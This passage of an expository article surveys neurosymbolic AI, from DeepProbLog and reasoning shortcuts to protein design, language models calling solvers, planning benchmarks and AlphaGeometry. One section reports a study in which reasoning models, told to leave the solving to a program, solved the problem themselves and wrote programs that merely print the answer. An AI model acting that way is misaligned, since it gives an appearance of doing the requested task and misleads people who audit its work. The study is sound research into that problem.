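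In plain ProbLog, the programmer supplies these probabilities or fits them to data. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) adds neural predicates, whose probabilities are the outputs of a neural network. A neural predicate is a statement with blanks, such as "image *X* shows digit *Y*".

### Adding two uncertain digits

The standard example adds two handwritten digits. It needs one neural predicate, "digit", and one rule:

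addition(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) ← digit(*X*, *A*), digit(*Y*, *B*), *Z* = *A* + *B*

Suppose that the network gives these invented probabilities for two images:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second image | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The digits can sum to 3 in four ways: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The program multiplies the two probabilities in each case and adds the results:

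0.10 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.3525

The training examples give the sum of each pair but never the individual digits. If the correct sum is 3, the error is −ln(0.3525), or about 1.04, and it would be zero if the program were certain of 3. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, use the chain rule of calculus to pass this error back to the network:

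d*L*/d*θ* = d*L*/d*P* × Σ_*i* (d*P*/d*p_i* × d*p_i*/d*θ*)

Here *L* is the error, *P* is the probability of the correct sum, *p_i* is one of the network's output probabilities and *θ* is one of its weights. The rule determines d*P*/d*p_i*. Raising the first image's probability of being a 1 by 0.01 raises *P* by 0.005, because the second image has a 0.50 chance of being a 2. Raising the first image's probability of being a 7 doesn't change *P*, because no digit added to 7 gives 3. The last factor, d*p_i*/d*θ*, comes from the usual method for training networks.

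The case 1 + 2 accounts for 0.30 of the 0.3525, or 85%. The network gave the first image only a 60% chance of being a 1, so the update raises that probability and lowers the others. Other pairs remove the doubt that this pair leaves. Two images that sum to 0 must both be zeros, and once the network can recognise zeros, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that sum to 1.

In Manhaeve and colleagues' tests, this program learned faster and became more accurate than a network that classified pairs of images directly as one of the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the rules, a program trained on single digits could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors compound.

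This test uses images, as does much of the field's evidence. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) chose five benchmarks common in earlier work. Four consist of images, and the fifth, CLUTRR, of short texts about families. In digit addition, the difficult part is perception and the rule is trivial, so success provides little evidence about performance on tables or text.

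DeepProbLog passed some tests without images. In one, the programmer wrote a sorting procedure that repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, but left out the decision whether to swap them. A network learned that decision from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier hybrid that had to learn the same decision scored only 21% on the long lists after training on lists of four. But the programmer had supplied nearly all of the sorting algorithm, and the network only had to learn which of two numbers is larger. On short arithmetic word problems, DeepProbLog and the earlier hybrid were both about 96% accurate.

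### The cost of counting every case

The calculation for the sum of 3 is an example of weighted model counting, which multiplies the probabilities within each combination of basic facts that makes the answer true, then adds up the products. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so a fast general method for it could also be used to count the solutions of any logical formula quickly. Computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

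The number of cases grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Ten pairs of single digits sum to 9, but 100 pairs of numbers with up to two digits sum to 99, and ten billion pairs with up to ten digits sum to 9,999,999,999. A program that listed every pair would have to do so repeatedly during training.

People avoid this by adding column by column. All they need from the previous column is whether to carry a 1, so a program that works this way needs only about 20 small products per column, or 200 for ten-digit numbers. Knowledge compilation looks for such savings automatically. It turns the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. In Mary's case, the circuit can't simply add the probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake, because that would count nights with both events twice. It uses cases that do not overlap, an earthquake or a burglary without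 an earthquake:

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14

The same circuit also provides the derivatives for training. A circuit gives an exact answer, but not every problem divides into columns. Marra and colleagues warn that circuits can become exponentially large, so building or storing one may be impossible. Other methods save time by giving up some exactness:

- Keeping only the likeliest cases. Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog, can do this. If it kept only 1 + 2 in the example above, it would estimate the probability as 0.30 instead of 0.3525. Training would then ignore the other cases, including the right one if the network's early guesses were poor.
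- Sampling. The program draws digits at random, according to the network's probabilities, and checks how often they give the right sum. The estimate can be right on average, but it is noisy. For two ten-digit numbers, an untrained network that guessed evenly would find the right sum about once in ten billion draws.
- Stopping early. Some algorithms return a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true probability, but the range may be too wide to be useful.
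- Learning the calculation. A system called A-NeSI trains a second network to predict the result of the symbolic calculation. This is fast once training is over, but somebody has to check how good the predictions are, and the step that people could previously read is now inside a network.

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, measured training times for DeepProbLog and Scallop. On digit addition the times were nearly equal, at 5.8 milliseconds per example for DeepProbLog and 6.5 for Scallop. On a task that asked whether a picture showed a red shape above a blue circle, which involves many pairs of objects, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13. DeepProbLog was also slower on a task without images, in which random vectors stood for people and places (21 milliseconds against 1.5), and it used almost 13 times as much memory. Scallop also has a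 more efficient implementation, so the differences are not all due to approximation.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Since DeepProbLog's training examples do not label the individual digits, only the rule gives the network's outputs their meaning. If the rule allows more than one meaning, the system can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it satisfies its rules and answers correctly but its symbols mean something unintended. One example, which Marra and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, is the driving system that classifies pedestrians as red lights.

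In a simple case, the possible shortcuts can be counted. The road ahead can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. A network that always classifies the same situation in the same way must recognise "neither", because the car may drive on only in that situation. But it can classify each of the other three situations as any of those three, and the car will still stop whenever it should. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible ways to classify the four situations, only one of which is intended. More examples of the same kind cannot rule out the other 26, because all 27 lead to the right decisions.

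Digit addition has no such shortcut if the training data include every possible pair. But suppose every training pair has one even and one odd digit. The network could then swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. The even digit in each pair would go up by one and the odd digit would go down by one, so every sum would still be right. Given a 2 and a 4, however, the program would answer 8 instead of 6.

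Marra and colleagues describe a variant in which the sum is also an image and the only rule is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network can satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the training data include every sum up to 9, this is the only shortcut, because a network that classified 1 as *k* would have to classify 2 as 2*k* and 9 as 9*k*. Since 9*k* must be a single digit, *k* can only be 0 or 1.

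Trained systems sometimes give right answers for wrong reasons. Stein and colleagues compared systems trained with Scallop with prompted ones, in which a general-purpose model identifies the symbols without further training. Among the questions that only the trained system answered correctly, it had identified the true symbols for none of those about family texts, 14% of those about scenes of coloured objects and 16% of those about leaves. These percentages exclude the questions that both systems answered correctly. Training with incomplete rules can reward a network for getting the facts wrong. For one family text, the rules could not derive the answer from the true relationships, but they produced it when Scallop's network supplied a false one, that Benjamin is Timothy's son.

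One remedy is to train on a second task that uses the same symbols. If the driving data also include an emergency vehicle, which must stop only for pedestrians, the number of possible sets of meanings falls from 27 to four. Under the three unintended sets, the model misclassifies the traffic light only when a pedestrian is present. But this remedy requires data and rules for the second task.

A more direct remedy is a concept bottleneck. The network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "pedestrian", and the system bases its decision on these alone. The network learns the intended meanings because people label the concepts in the training data. The disadvantage is that this requires the labelling DeepProbLog was meant to avoid. Some versions replace human labels with a pretrained model, but Marra and colleagues caution that these versions may inherit that model's mistakes.

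Stein and colleagues prefer prompted general-purpose models, which have already learned the ordinary meanings of words. The best prompted system beat the best trained one by 39 percentage points on the family texts and by 15 on the coloured objects, but trailed it by 11 to 31 points on the other three benchmarks. These tests used models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Language models can also make mistakes when they translate a problem into symbols.

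The danger is smaller outside perception, where most symbols have predefined meanings. But shortcuts can still affect any symbol that a network has to infer, such as the relationships in the family texts.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Rules can also restrict a network's outputs, for example through semantic loss, a penalty that Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule, and training adds it to the usual error. Suppose a bank's network has separate outputs for "approve" and "refuse", and exactly one must be true. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the penalty is −ln(0.74), or about 0.30. The penalty shrinks as training makes contradictory outputs less likely.

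But this method does not check new applications. The network might give one of them 0.60 for "approve" and 0.55 for "refuse", and a program that accepts every output above 0.5 would both approve and refuse the loan. A hard constraint at run time prevents this. Chiatti and colleagues describe layers that assign zero probability to any forbidden combination of outputs. In this example, the layer would rule out "both" and "neither", and compare "approve only" (0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27) with "refuse only" (0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22). Approval would have a probability of 0.27/0.49, or about 55%, so the bank would approve the loan.

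A hard constraint guarantees only what the rule states, so the bank will always make exactly one decision, but it may be the wrong one. Hard constraints can also need more computation, because a guarantee may require an exact calculation, while an approximate penalty is often good enough for training. If the rule is wrong, enforcing it makes the results worse.

### Designing proteins with a constraint solver

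Hard constraints have been useful in protein design, where the input contains no images. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 types, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Designers often choose a shape, given as a list of atomic coordinates, and then look for an amino acid sequence that will fold into it.

Many of the neural programs for this task, such as ProteinMPNN, choose amino acids one at a time and cannot revise earlier choices. In a hypothetical example, three sequences that begin with alanine each have a probability of 20%, and one that begins with arginine has a probability of 40%. A program that picks the most likely amino acid at each step will start with alanine, which has a total probability of 60%, and end up with a 20% sequence instead of the 40% one.

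Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design*, separate the scoring of sequences from the search for the best one. Their system, EffieDes, works as follows:

1. A neural network takes the coordinates and produces a table of 20 × 20 scores for every pair of positions less than 1.5 nanometres apart, with one score for each combination of amino acids.
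2. The score of a whole sequence is the sum of the matching entries, *E*(*s*) = Σ *E_ij*(*s_i*, *s_j*), and a lower score means a better fit to the shape.
3. The designer adds hard constraints, such as a limit on the number of amino acid types.
4. A solver called toulbar2 searches for the sequence with the lowest score that meets all the constraints. For small proteins, it can prove that no other sequence has a lower score. For large ones, a faster approximate method takes over.

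Exact training has the same counting problem. To turn a score into a probability, the program would have to add up a term for every possible sequence, and a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. *Efficient Neuro-symbolic Learning* (2025), a set of slides on this kind of method, describes the usual alternative, called pseudo-likelihood. The training program hides one amino acid at a time and predicts it from all the others, so it compares only 20 options each time and never runs the solver. Pseudo-likelihood is poor at learning which combinations to strongly avoid, so Defresne and colleagues use a variant that ignores a random 10% of the pair tables during training.

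The training data contain the actual sequences, so the network can't swap the meanings of alanine and arginine as it could swap 2 and 3 in the digit example. A designer can also trace a sequence's score to particular pairs of positions. But a protein with 100 positions can have up to 4,950 tables of 400 numbers each, and the network that fills them in is opaque.

Defresne and colleagues first tested how often EffieDes, given the shape of a natural protein, predicted the amino acid found at each position. On small proteins it matched 33.0% of positions, against 17.9% for Rosetta, an established physics-based program. This test only measures resemblance to natural sequences, and designers often want proteins that do not exist in nature.

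The second test limited the number of amino acid types. The best sequence for one small barrel-shaped protein used 12 types. The solver also found sequences with only seven, six and five, fewer than in any known natural protein of this kind. These sequences are certain to respect the limit, but only other programs' predictions support the claim that they would fold correctly. ESMFold predicted the right shape for all but one of the seven-type designs, while AlphaFold2 gave more mixed results.

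The third test, which included laboratory work, started from a bacterial protein that forms rings of six identical copies. The goal was to design two versions, A and B, that would form rings with each other but not with copies of themselves. In living bacteria, 12 of the 14 pairs designed with EffieDes gave a signal well above the controls, against 2 of 10 for ProteinMPNN. The samples are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The signal shows that A attaches to B, but not whether A avoids other copies of A. The evidence for that comes mostly from computed scores. The EffieDes designs also scored better on average under ProteinMPNN's own scoring, which suggests that ProteinMPNN's weakness was its one-at-a-time search rather than what it had learned about proteins.

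The last test was to design a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, against a variant of the COVID-19 virus that an existing nanobody no longer recognised. The team tested nine designs in the laboratory, eight from ProteinMPNN and one from EffieDes, and only the EffieDes design attached to its target. It also blocked the virus protein from attaching to the human receptor that the virus uses to enter cells. Defresne and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since a single design cannot establish a success rate. The comparison was uneven, because EffieDes worked only on the three most stable of the shapes for which ProteinMPNN had already designed sequences. The paper discloses that two members of the team advise a protein-design company and own shares in it.

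## Logic puzzles and plans: language models that call a solver

EffieDes gives its solver a table of scores, but many problems arrive as text, which a solver can't read. Formalisation is the translation of such a problem into a formal language. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, give this job to a language model:

1. The model reads the problem, along with instructions and a few examples of the notation, and writes it as formal statements.
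2. A solver derives the answer from those statements.
3. If the solver reports an error, such as a formula that breaks the grammar, the system returns the message and the faulty formula to the model, which tries again.
4. A last step turns the solver's answer back into words.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way but handles errors differently. The language model translates each problem ten times, and the theorem prover Prover9 works on each translation. LINC discards translations with syntax errors and takes the most common answer from the rest.

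### One golf tournament, two formalisations

Pan and colleagues give an example about a golf tournament with five players: Amy, Dan, Eli, Eve and Rob. Dan took second place, ahead of Eve. Amy did worse than Eve but better than Eli. Who came third? If 1 stands for first place and 5 for last, the correct formalisation is:

- Dan = 2
- Amy > Eve
- Dan < Eve
- Amy < Eli
- all five numbers are different

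Five golfers can finish in 120 orders, and Dan is second in 24 of them. Eve must finish after Dan, Amy after Eve, and Eli after Amy, so these three came third, fourth and fifth. Rob therefore came first, and the answer is Eve.

GPT-4 got one sign wrong and wrote Dan > Eve. With Dan second, Eve must now be first. The solver's derivation is valid, but its conclusion is false, since Rob won. The solver reports no error, because three finishing orders satisfy the faulty statements. Somebody has to compare the formula with the English sentence to find the mistake.

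### The gains of 2023

Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on five sets of problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words, and Logic-LM with GPT-4 but no error correction.

| Dataset | Content | Model alone | Step by step | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Deductions about invented creatures | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | Facts and rules in simple sentences | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
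| FOLIO | Arguments written by experts | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | Ordering puzzles, such as the golfers | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | Law school admission test | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.4% over step-by-step reasoning is a relative figure, averaged over three models. With GPT-4, the average gain was about five percentage points, and on PrOntoQA the solver made the results worse. On the law school questions, only a third of GPT-4's formalisations ran. For the others, Logic-LM fell back on the step-by-step answer, so most of its score on those questions did not come from the solver.

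Sending error messages back to the model raised the share of formulas that ran from 33% to 40%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60% to 59%. The messages help a model write valid formulas, but not necessarily correct ones.

As a control, Olausson and colleagues had the model write logical formulas and then work out the answer itself. This was no better than answering directly, so the gains came from the prover and not from writing the problem in logic. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 points higher than with step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. ProofWriter's short, computer-generated sentences are probably easier to translate into logic than FOLIO's.

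Some of the FOLIO failures came from facts too obvious to state. One problem says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The model did not add that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, the model encoded "Nazi German politician" as a single symbol, so the prover could not conclude that the man was German. In both cases the system answered "uncertain". Missing facts usually have this effect, though a reversed sign can make such a system give a definite but wrong answer.

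### Does a solver still help?

The models of 2023 were weak reasoners by later standards. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested the newer GPT-4o. On hard logic-grid puzzles, where the task is to work out who lives in which house, its accuracy was 9% with step-by-step reasoning and 62% with a solver and one worked example. But on EntailmentBank, whose questions require chains of inference from facts in ordinary language, using the solver lowered accuracy from 82% to 27%. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem has many combinations to search and requires little unstated knowledge.

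Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning trace before answering. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested four models that are, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, on meeting schedules, trips and logic grids. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and task, the models did worse when they formalised the problem for a solver than when they solved it directly.

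It also failed to bring the expected advantage on large problems. A solver was expected to help there because a longer puzzle adds only a few lines to the formalisation but multiplies the number of possible answers. In 10 of 12 cases, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest. Most mistakes of meaning were wrongly written constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. The study deliberately used minimal prompts, so its results reflect plain use rather than the best a solver can offer.

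*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the solver to test formalisations. The language model drafts up to 20 plans and writes a program from each. Since every question has exactly one right answer, the system discards any program that allows no answer or more than one, then takes the most common answer from the rest. With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy on the law school questions from 45% to 78%.

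This test would catch the reversed sign in the golf puzzle, because the faulty statements allow either Rob or Amy to be third. But if the question were "Who won?", the faulty program would give one definite answer, Eve, and pass. The test also works only for questions with a single right answer, and a question about when to meet often has several.

On the law school questions, the method still helped some reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 83.0% to 93.8% with a solver, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% without one and 95.4% with one. These comparisons favour the solver method, because it had ten attempts at each question and the unaided model had one. The method still scored higher when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had equal numbers of attempts with and without it.

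Adding a solver no longer reliably improves the accuracy of reasoning models, and the result depends on how carefully the system checks the translation. *SAT-RL* (2026) tries to improve the translation by training models with reinforcement learning to plan and refine their solver calls.

### When the program only repeats an answer

Calling a solver is also attractive because people can read the formal program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, checked whether that program really produces the answer. They collected 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models told to formalise each problem and leave the solving to the program. In 85% of cases, the model did the solver's job in its reasoning trace by trying values and ruling them out, and it often reached a complete answer before it had written the program.

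Most programs then computed the answer again, so the extra work was merely wasteful. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 just printed it. A person can read every line of a program that only prints the answer without learning why the answer is right. When the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. When the trace was right, checking the output did not distinguish the two kinds of program.

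Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only a quarter. Hiding the numbers removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy. The model saw placeholders, and the program received the actual values only when it ran. Hiding the values also makes the program more informative to read, because a model without the data can't work out the answer and write it in.

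### Plans: propose, then verify

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models cannot plan reliably by themselves but can suggest plans. In his 2024 LLM-Modulo proposal, which reverses the roles in Logic-LM, the language model proposes a plan and a sound verifier tests it against a formal description of the actions. If the plan fails, the verifier returns its criticisms to the model, which tries again.

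Suppose a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London, and a language model writes the plan. Under the problem description, the truck can drive only between connected cities and can unload only what it carries. A verifier checks the plan action by action and rejects it at the first forbidden step. Any plan that passes is valid under the description, however the model arrived at it. But the model may never find a valid plan, and if the description leaves out fuel, the verifier will accept a plan in which the truck runs out of it.

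Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) show in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* how good language models have become at proposing plans. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks to stack. The language models received formal descriptions of the tasks and had no tools, and a verifier called VAL checked each plan. The classical planners, symbolic search programs, had 30 minutes per task.

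The researchers also replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. The table gives the number of tasks solved, including results from the study's 2026 revision.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
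| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for tasks like these. When the names changed, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. In its reasoning traces, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never recognised, the same drop as in the other four.

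Language models and classical planners have different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 planetary-rover tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

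### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small stacks but failed completely on larger ones. Marcus called the paper a "knockout blow" and took it to show that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms.

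Critics answered that the test partly measured how much a model can write. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for 15. The objection is strong at 15 disks, where the list of moves may exceed a model's output limit, but weak at eight. Critics also pointed out that a model can write a short program that solves the puzzle at any size. This is a fair defence of models with tools, but it also supports Marcus's advice to leave such work to an algorithm.

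Marcus dismisses the replies as "weak sauce" and notes that the most widely shared one was an error-ridden, AI-generated joke, but the objection about length doesn't depend on who wrote it. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, a later model, found a valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than the 1,023 moves that ten disks require. That was a single plan for a lift-control task, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve the ten-disk puzzle.

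The block-moving experiment in which a hybrid robot system outperformed neural models used a version of the same puzzle. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University released it in February 2026. According to Marcus, the hybrid combined a neural network with a symbolic planner and used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural models. He concedes the hybrid was purpose-built. The neural models were vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images, so their failures may have come from perception or movement as well as planning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about puzzles given as text.

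### A company policy turned into logic

Amazon sells a version of this division of labour called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A language model turns the policy into named variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the exchange into the same variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

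Suppose a policy reads "Employees with 12 months' service may take parental leave", and a chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that she may take it. The obvious formalisation is "if service is at least 12 months, leave is allowed". This rule doesn't contradict the chatbot's answer, because it doesn't cover people with shorter service. To reject the answer, the solver needs the rule "leave is allowed if *and only if* service is at least 12 months", which the company surely meant but did not quite write.

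Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* that stating what to prove was always by far the hardest part of formal reasoning. Language models now write imperfect first drafts, but he still considers translating ambiguous language the main unsolved difficulty. He adds that every proof depends on axioms people have to assume.

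Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. This is the company's own figure and a maximum, so customers can't use it to predict how often the checks will be right about their own policies. A solver's derivations are sound by design, so the errors that matter most to customers are likely to be in the translation, as with the parental leave rule.

### Is a coding agent neurosymbolic?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files and write and run code. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Anthropic's agent Claude Code is neurosymbolic and that this is why it works so well. His evidence is the agent's leaked source code. He found that its central file, 3,167 lines long, is largely a single if–then structure with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He counts this structure, and any ordinary code that a model calls,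 as classical symbolic AI.

Marcus is right by a broad definition, since a neural network and explicit rules each do part of the work. His claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic part, and not because of a better language model, is much weaker. Testing it would require varying one while keeping the other fixed, and he cites no such test. Even the symbolic part is hard to read. Marcus admits that the code is "a mess", and few people could follow a decision through its 12 levels of conditions.

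The more important objection is that, although anyone can read the program an agent runs and check its output, the code does not show why the network wrote that program rather than another. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that readable inputs and outputs are not enough to audit a model, and neither is its written reasoning, which may not match the computation. He wants systems to pass through several checkpoints before reaching an answer. Each would hold a value with a meaning that people understand, and changing that value would change everything after it.

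In Yang's example, a customer asks for a refund, and the system has to state the refund amount as a separate value before it acts. A person or a rule can then inspect and correct the amount, even though the network that proposed it remains opaque. Yang's paper is a proposal without experiments, and he concedes that most existing systems of this kind have small networks and cover one narrow task.

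Tool use alone doesn't provide such checkpoints, but developers can add some of them to an agent. For example, a rule can block every command that deletes files until a person approves it, much as a proof checker in mathematics rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. The rule works without information about why the network issued the command, so it can't provide that information to the person who has to approve it.

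## Olympiad mathematics: neural search with symbolic deduction and proof checking

In mathematics, a program can check every step that a neural network proposes. The usual test for systems that combine the two is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write complete proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours.

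### One extra point

Suppose that a triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, use this exercise to explain AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for plane geometry:

1. A symbolic engine derives every fact that follows from the given ones by its rules, then every fact that follows from those, until nothing new appears. On this problem it stops without a proof.
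2. A language model receives the problem and proposes one extra point: D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. The diagram now contains two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and both triangles share the side AD, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems the program repeats the last two steps up to 16 times, keeping the 512 most promising sets of extra points. Mathematicians call a point like D an auxiliary construction. The engine can't supply one, because its rules only relate objects already in the diagram, and there are infinitely many possible points to add.

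One part of the engine applies a list of Horn clauses about geometry. The other does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it can derive *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, because these rearrange to *a* + *c* = 2*b* and *a* + *c* = 2*d*. Each part passes its new facts to the other until neither can add any.

### Training on invented theorems

The language model needed many examples of proofs with extra points, but people have written very few geometry proofs in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program drew nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the engine on each. For every fact the engine derived, the program worked backwards to find the smallest set of conditions and steps needed to prove it.

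In one random diagram, the engine derived that line HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof used two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw HA or BC. The program removed these points from the problem statement and made adding them the first step of the proof, which turned the diagram into an exercise with a worked solution.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million problems with proofs, and 9 million of those proofs needed extra points. They trained the language model first on the full set and then on the 9 million. The model has 151 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. None of the problems in the main test appeared in the training data.

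That test consists of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. AlphaGeometry solved 25, and Trinh and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed or replaced:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with extra points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with extra points | 21 |
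| AlphaGeometry, without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

During the test, the model only proposes points, yet it did worse when trained only on proofs with extra points. Training it to predict the engine's deductions as well seems to help it choose points that the engine can use.

The 30 problems are not a fair sample of IMO geometry, because AlphaGeometry's formal language can't express inequalities or problems that combine geometry with counting. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the first AlphaGeometry solves only 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and its successor solves 84%.

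### How much did the network contribute?

According to the table, 11 of the 25 solutions depended on points the network added, and the system solved seven more problems with the network than with hand-written heuristics. Two later studies suggest that the network contributed less than this.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, returned to an algebraic technique from the 1970s. Wu's method gives every point coordinates, writes the conditions and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and tests whether the conclusion follows. For the triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The equal sides give *c*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0, and the conclusion that the angles are equal becomes *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. If *c* is not zero, the first equation forces *c* = 2*x*, which makes the second one true. The proof needs no extra point.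 The method also finds the condition that *c* is not zero, which only means that B and C are different points.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with the same method, although their software could not express four of the 30. On a laptop, the method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 problems without a neural network. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, slightly more than the estimated 25.9 for an average gold medallist.

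Sinha and colleagues call the combination that solved 21 problems classic, but the engine's algebra was new in AlphaGeometry. They also claim that the combination solved six more problems than any traditional method, but the engine with hand-written heuristics had already solved 18, so the lead was three.

The second study used no neural network and did better than AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, which calculates the position of every point in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet in one point or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It adds a random selection of these points, runs its own engine, and tries another selection if that fails. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30. An IMO gold medallist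 checked its proofs by hand. Even when HAGeo chose the extra points entirely at random, it solved 25.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, the random-points method solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263. Of the 136 hardest problems, AlphaGeometry and the random-points method solved 15 each, and HAGeo solved 35.

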